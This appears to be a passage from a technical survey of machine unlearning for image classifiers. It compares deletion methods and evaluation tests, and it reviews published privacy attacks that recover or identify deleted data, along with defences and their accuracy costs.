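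The training data contain every combination of a few colours and shapes exactly once. With four of each there are 16 records, and the larger versions have 64 and 256. A small network assigns a probability to every pair. The original network should give all pairs equal probability, while a network retrained without the red circle should give the red circle almost none and divide the rest equally among the other pairs. To test a deletion, the evaluator draws samples from the edited network, about four per pair, and counts how often the requested pair appears. At these sample sizes, the test reports a deletion only if the pair never appears.

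| Procedure | 16 records | 64 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.18% | 1.90% | 1.84% |
| Retraining from scratch | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.90% |
| Rollback | 2.19% | 1.92% | 1.86% |
| Rollback and repair training | 77.84% | 19.93% | 3.23% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 85.90% | 39.35% | 12.10% |

The figures are the share of trials in which the test detected the requested deletion. The rate of about 2% with no change is due to chance, because a pair with its normal probability of 1/16 is missing from 60 samples with a probability of $(15/16)^{60}$, or 2.1%.

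Rollback erased everything the network had learned, including any trace of the requested pair, the red circle. According to the paper's appendix, Luo and colleagues trained the original network on all the records at once in every step. Each of its 800 updates therefore included the requested pair, and subtracting them all restored the random starting weights exactly. Rollback appears to have no effect because an untrained network apparently gives all pairs roughly equal probabilities, as the original does. To pass the test, a network has to learn from the other records that the red circle is missing, so the 2.19% is not evidence that the pair's influence survived.

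"Rollback and repair" was therefore a short retraining from scratch, with 80 updates instead of 800 and a third of the original learning rate. Continued training used the same 80 updates but started from the trained network, and it did better at every size. All of the benefit came from the repair training, and rollback only removed a useful starting point. The experiment doesn't show how rollback would perform when only a few mini-batches contain the record.

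Luo and colleagues' adaptation of the untrained-teacher method scored about 2% for a similar reason. The teacher gives the requested pair an ordinary probability, so the student has nothing to change.

An edited network should look as if only the deleted record were missing. Luo and colleagues count a record as covered if the test detects its deletion at least 90% of the time and reports it at most 5% of the time after the deletion of any other record. Retraining covered every record. Gradient ascent had a 100% detection rate but covered no records, because it distorted the rest of the distribution so badly that the test also reported unrequested deletions. The highest coverage by any approximate method was 97.9% for 16 records, 29.2% for 64 and 16.5% for 256.

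Some of these failures come from the settings. UNDIAL, for example, lowered the requested pair's logit by 3, which cuts its odds to about 5% of their original value. Even if the network matched that target exactly, the pair would be absent from 60 samples only about 82% of the time, so the method could not reach the required 90%.

Several methods covered far more records when they were given more than the 80 updates used for most figures in the table. Of 28 configurations, five covered all 256 records, each after 800 updates. Continued training left the deleted pair at 58% of its normal probability after 80 updates and at 0.05% after 800. But retraining also took 800 updates, so the longer runs saved no training. The study didn't test random labels, and its network memorised coloured shapes, which is a very different task from classifying photographs.

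The same researchers also tested 502 models on two datasets of photographs. A membership attack missed many deletions, even though they had retrained the network without the image. For 7.8% of the images in one comparison, the attack detected the deletion only when it could use internal features of the network beyond those the final layer uses. On the coloured shapes, a test that counted colours and shapes separately covered no records, while counting colour-shape pairs in the same samples covered all of them. An evaluator may therefore see no change after unlearning because the test measures the wrong thing.

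### Which records are hard to forget

How much there is to remove depends on how many examples the network has memorised, meaning it gets them right only because it trained on them. Mirlach and colleagues' accuracy figures give a rough measure of this. After a 10% deletion on CIFAR-10, the original network classified 100% of the forgotten images correctly and the retrained one 94.3%, a gap of about 6 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 100% and 59.5%, a gap of about 40 points. The larger gap fits the attack's much greater success on the original Tiny-ImageNet network.

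Relabelling does not distinguish images the network has memorised from those it would have recognised without training on them. A well-trained network is confident about both, so relabelling pushes its confidence down almost equally hard for both, although only the predictions for memorised images should change much. The network then gives the typical photograph's correct label too low a probability, or the owner stops early and leaves the unusual photograph memorised.

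Random forget sets contain mostly typical examples, so they can make a method look safer than it is. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, deliberately chose vulnerable examples. After unlearning based on gradient ascent, their attack identified at least 20% of the targeted images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones. It identified up to 54% of the targeted seven-word sequences in a language model's training text at the same error rate. They argue that U-LiRA also understates the risk when it attacks randomly chosen examples.

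However, an attack can succeed on an image for reasons unrelated to whether the network trained on it. Cadet and colleagues attacked ten CIFAR-100 networks retrained without the forget set, and the attack still labelled 10% of the forget set as forgotten images in all ten. These images are presumably easy for any network to classify, and an evaluator without the retrained networks would mistake them for failures of unlearning.

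Retained examples similar to the ones being unlearned leave less to remove, because a retrained network learns much the same thing from them. But the correction also harms performance most on these examples, as Dolgova and Stich showed for wrong labels. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in two methods that suppress the requested pair while training on the others. With 256 records, pairs that shared a colour or a shape with the requested one made up 11.8% of the alternatives but caused more than three-quarters of the false alarms.

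The size of the request can change the direction of the error. On Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn's attack score was 46.4% after a 1% deletion, which is slightly too much forgetting, and 58.0% after a 50% deletion, which is too little. The accuracy that unlearning should match also changes with the size of the request. A network retrained without 1% of the images classified 61.5% of them correctly, while one retrained without half of the images classified only 48.3% correctly, because it had far fewer pictures to learn from. An owner who tunes relabelling on one request therefore can't assume that the same settings will suit the next.

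## What the corrected model reveals about the deleted data

Comparing a corrected network with a retrained one shows whether deleted records still influence the corrected network, but not whether the deletion reveals which records were deleted. Even perfect retraining without those records changes the network, and someone who observes the change may be able to work out which ones were removed. The Streisand effect is a special case, in which the corrected network alone behaves oddly enough to reveal them.

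### Comparing the network before and after

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested the first attack of this kind. The attacker queries the original and corrected networks with the same record, then uses the difference between their output probabilities to judge whether the owner deleted it. On five datasets, this often worked better than an ordinary membership inference attack, especially on networks that generalise well. Such a network might give the correct label a probability of 95% for both training images and new ones, so an ordinary attack can't tell them apart. But if the probability for one image falls to 90% after a deletion while similar images stay at 95%, that image was probably the deleted one. The attack also worked when the owner deleted several records together or added new ones at the same time.

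An attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning can learn more. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, recovered features and labels of the deleted data after both exact and approximate unlearning.

A linear classifier shows why a small, targeted correction makes this easier. If the owner removes a record $x^*$ with label $y$ by single-gradient correction, the weight matrix changes by

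$$W'' - W_t = \frac{\eta m}{b}\,(p - e_y)\,x^{*\top}$$

where $p$ is the output at the initial weights. Every row of this difference is a multiple of the deleted record. Only the row for the true label has a negative multiple, so the attacker learns the label too. If each category also has a bias term, dividing a row by the change in its bias gives the exact record. In a deep network, the same calculation on the last layer gives the record's features instead of its pixels.

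Rollback mixes the record with the other examples in its batches, which makes the record harder to extract. Retraining with a new random seed should hide the record even better, because all the weights change for reasons unrelated to it.

Relabelling can overshoot, which can help an attacker who sees only the network's outputs. In Foster and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, relabelling lowered accuracy on the removed images far more than retraining did. If the network's answers on other images changed little, an attacker who compared its answers before and after the deletion would find many more of the deleted images with relabelling than with retraining.

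Removing too little of the deleted data's influence can make that data harder to identify. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tests an attack that sorts images into deleted, retained and unseen, using the probability the model gives the correct label before and after the deletion. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 80.0% of the time after retraining and 74.9% after gradient ascent. The researchers attribute the difference to approximate methods leaving some of the deleted images' influence in place, so the model's outputs on some of those images change as little as its outputs on retained ones.

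All these attacks require access to both versions. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* calls this unrealistic because owners usually replace the old network at once. But an attacker could save the old network's outputs in advance, and anyone who has downloaded its weights still has them. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who request a deletion also have a good reason to compare the two versions, to check that the owner complied.

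### Finding the missing category

The label-leakage study, from April 2026, assumes an attacker who has only the corrected network and wants to know which categories the owner deleted. It covers both relabelling and rollback (its "amnesiac" method subtracts recorded updates). The researchers trained LeNet, a small network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They deleted one or three of the ten categories. This is the accuracy left on a single deleted category:

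| Dataset | Relabelling | Rollback | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00% | 0.06% | 28.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| SVHN | 0.00% | 0.91% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 0.94% | 0.08% |

The 28.30% is surprising, since a network trained from scratch without a digit should not learn to output it. The MNIST baseline may not have been trained entirely from scratch. The rollback results are also much better than Gogineni and Nadimi's. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 categories was 76.3%, close to the 77.6% after retraining, so the researchers presumably used repair training or avoided subtracting whole batches.

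One of their attacks needs the weights and a few training examples. The attacker keeps the corrected network's feature layers fixed and trains many new last layers, some on retained data and some on data the network was not trained on. A last layer trained on retained data should resemble the network's own more closely. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, learns to separate the two groups using the differences in their weights.

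The other attack requires no data. For each category, the attacker searches for the input that the network most confidently assigns to that category. The search usually reaches high confidence for retained categories but not for deleted ones. An attacker who has the weights can follow gradients, while one who can only query the network has to mutate and recombine random images.

The success rate is the share of all ten categories that the attacker correctly identifies as deleted or retained. The researchers compare it with 50% for random guessing, but an attacker who always answered "retained" would score 90% when one category is missing and 70% when three are. The table gives averages over the four datasets, using the confidence threshold for both inversion attacks:

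| Attack | Categories deleted | Relabelling | Rollback | Retrained | Always "retained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 92.50% | 90.93% | 93.75% | 90% |
| Inversion with weights | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.75% | 90% |
| Inversion by queries | 1 | 77.37% | 76.25% | 78.50% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 3 | 96.56% | 96.25% | 95.62% | 70% |
| Inversion with weights | 3 | 94.50% | 95.75% | 89.00% | 70% |
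| Inversion by queries | 3 | 77.62% | 75.88% | 77.08% | 70% |

When a single category is missing, the decision tree's 90.93% accuracy against rollback is barely better than always answering "retained", and the query attack is worse. Inversion with the weights clearly works, and so does the decision tree when three categories are missing.

The attacks succeed about as often against retrained networks as against corrected ones, so their success doesn't show that relabelling or rollback removed too little. They detect that a category is missing, and more thorough removal can't hide that. In a face-recognition network with one category per person, a missing category could reveal who asked for deletion. The owner could also remove the category's output, which would leave no output for the inversion attack to target, but anyone who knew the original list of categories would notice that one was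 missing.

### Risk to people who did not ask for deletion

A deletion can also expose the people whose data remain. Xue and colleagues' attack tries to tell retained images from unseen ones by the change in the probability of the correct label:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

The attack is based on the idea that a network stays confident about images it has memorised, while its confidence on unseen images varies more from one version to the next. It was 93.9% accurate for a ResNet18 retrained on CIFAR-10 after 5% of the data was deleted. Similar attacks were 84.2% accurate using only the original network's confidence and 85.8% accurate using only the retrained network's.

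Part of this advantage may come from a poor second training run. The retrained network's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.3% to 67.1%, a much larger drop than removing 5% of the data should cause. On SVHN, however, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, and using both networks still raised the attack's accuracy from about 70% to 82%.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* finds a higher risk even when the attacker sees only the new network. An ordinary membership attack recognised 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images before the deletion and 91% or 93% after retraining (the paper gives both figures). The paper's own attack, which uses both networks, recognised 96%. The researchers suggest that the network fits the retained examples more closely once the others are gone. Like Graves and colleagues' recall figures, these percentages don't account for false alarms, so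 they may overstate the added risk.

Neither study tests plain relabelling, rollback or single-gradient correction, but Xue and colleagues include SalUn, the version of relabelling that updates only selected weights. Their attack was less accurate after approximate unlearning than after retraining, but still beat the other attacks they tried. The effect of unlearning also depends on the method. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues report that gradient ascent often weakened the membership signal for both forgotten and retained data, while a method called Selective Fine-tuning and Targeted Confusion strengthened it for the retained data.

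### How quickly the network relearns

As with language models, a corrected classifier that relearns the deleted data much faster than a retrained one learns them has probably kept some of the original learning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, train the corrected network on the forget set again and add up its errors over $K$ epochs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[E_t - E^*\big]$$

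Here $E_t$ is the share of the forget set that the network gets wrong after $t$ epochs, and $E^*$ is the share it would still get wrong after full training. A network that got every image wrong for 45 epochs and every image right afterwards would score about 45.

In one comparison, relabelling slowed relearning much more than continued training on the retain set did, but less than retraining did. The scores were 30.82 for relabelling, 4.32 for continued training and 44.91 for retraining, where a higher score means slower relearning.

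The score depends partly on where the network starts. When Tran and Woo deleted 30% of Tiny-ImageNet, the relabelled network classified 51% of the deleted images correctly before any relearning, compared with 61% after continued training. General damage to the network can also slow relearning. SalUn scored high in their random-deletion tests, but in this test its accuracy on the retained training images was 57%, compared with 93% after retraining. The goal should therefore be to match the retrained network's score rather than to get the highest score.

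An attacker may not even need the deleted images. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, restored deleted categories using only the corrected network and the name of the category:

1. The attacker generates random feature vectors and passes them through the network's last layer.
2. For each retained category, the attacker keeps the vectors that the layer classifies most confidently, along with their labels.
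3. The attacker also keeps the least confident vectors, which lie near the boundaries between categories, and labels them as the deleted category.
4. The attacker trains only the last layer on both groups.

The researchers then tested the network on real images. They also tried an attack by Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), from *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, which averages the features of a few real images from the deleted category and uses the result to rebuild that category's weights in the last layer. The table shows accuracy on the deleted category for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten categories:

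| Method | Before relearning | With no real images | With five real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 32.7% | 10.5% |
| Continued training | 0.0% | 32.0% | 4.8% |
| Random labels | 12.8% | 71.6% | 41.5% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.0% | 70.5% | 40.9% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 44.4% |
| Untrained teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 70.9% |

The retrained network recognised about a third of the images even though it had never trained on the category, because features learned from other categories help to separate the missing one. Only recovery beyond that level is evidence of leftover learning. Recovery after random labelling exceeded that level by 39 percentage points, which agrees with Habbati and colleagues' finding that relabelled networks still group the deleted images together. Among the four approximate methods with false targets, the one that copies an untrained teacher looked the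 most thorough before relearning, but its network recovered the most afterwards.

The gap between random labeling and retraining depends on the dataset. Without real images, recovered accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.9% after random labeling and 46.7% after retraining. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 49.6% and 39.4%. Recovered accuracy was lower after SalUn than after retraining on both datasets. These experiments did not test rollback or single-gradient correction.

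### Defences and their costs

Keeping the old network private stops attackers from comparing it with the corrected one, unless they have already saved its weights or answers. It doesn't stop the label-leakage or relearning attacks, which use only the corrected network. Secrecy also makes it harder for the person who requested the deletion to check that anything changed.

Waiting to process many deletions together isn't a reliable alternative. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, the three-way attack became more accurate as the forget set grew. The same paper tests three other defences on a small network retrained on CIFAR-10:

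| Defence | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Returning only the predicted label | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 5$ | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 2$ | 33.7% | 47.0% |

If the network returns only labels, its accuracy doesn't change, but users lose the probabilities, and the attack still does much better than guessing. Dropout switches off random units during training, here 95% of those in the fully connected layers, so that the network memorises less. The researchers consider it the best compromise. Differential privacy limits each example's gradient and adds noise to every update, which makes the attack barely better than guessing but the network much less accurate. In tests by Xue and colleagues, it lowered their attack's accuracy to between 51% and 53% after retraining, but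 also lowered the networks' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points. Both dropout and differential privacy have to be part of the original training, so they can't protect a network that already exists.

Hu and colleagues tried disguising the weights and pruning the network. Both weakened their inversion attack but also made the corrected network less useful.

Relearning calls for changes to the features themselves. Ha and colleagues propose a defence that scatters the deleted category's features so that they no longer form a cluster. Tran and Woo instead mix a little random noise into the weights at every step, while continuing to train on the retain set:

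$$w_{t+1} = \alpha w_t + (1-\alpha)\,\xi_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; D_r)$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh set of random starting weights. With $\alpha$ at 0.9999, only 37% of the original weights would remain after 10,000 steps if the training term changed nothing. In the Tiny-ImageNet test, this brought accuracy closer to the retrained network's than relabelling did, and it slowed relearning, but relabelling came slightly closer on the membership score. If $\alpha$ is too small, the noise destroys the network's accuracy. The protection also depends on how the attacker trains. When Tran and Woo used Adam to retrain an image generator on deleted content, the versions with added noise relearned slightly faster than those without it.
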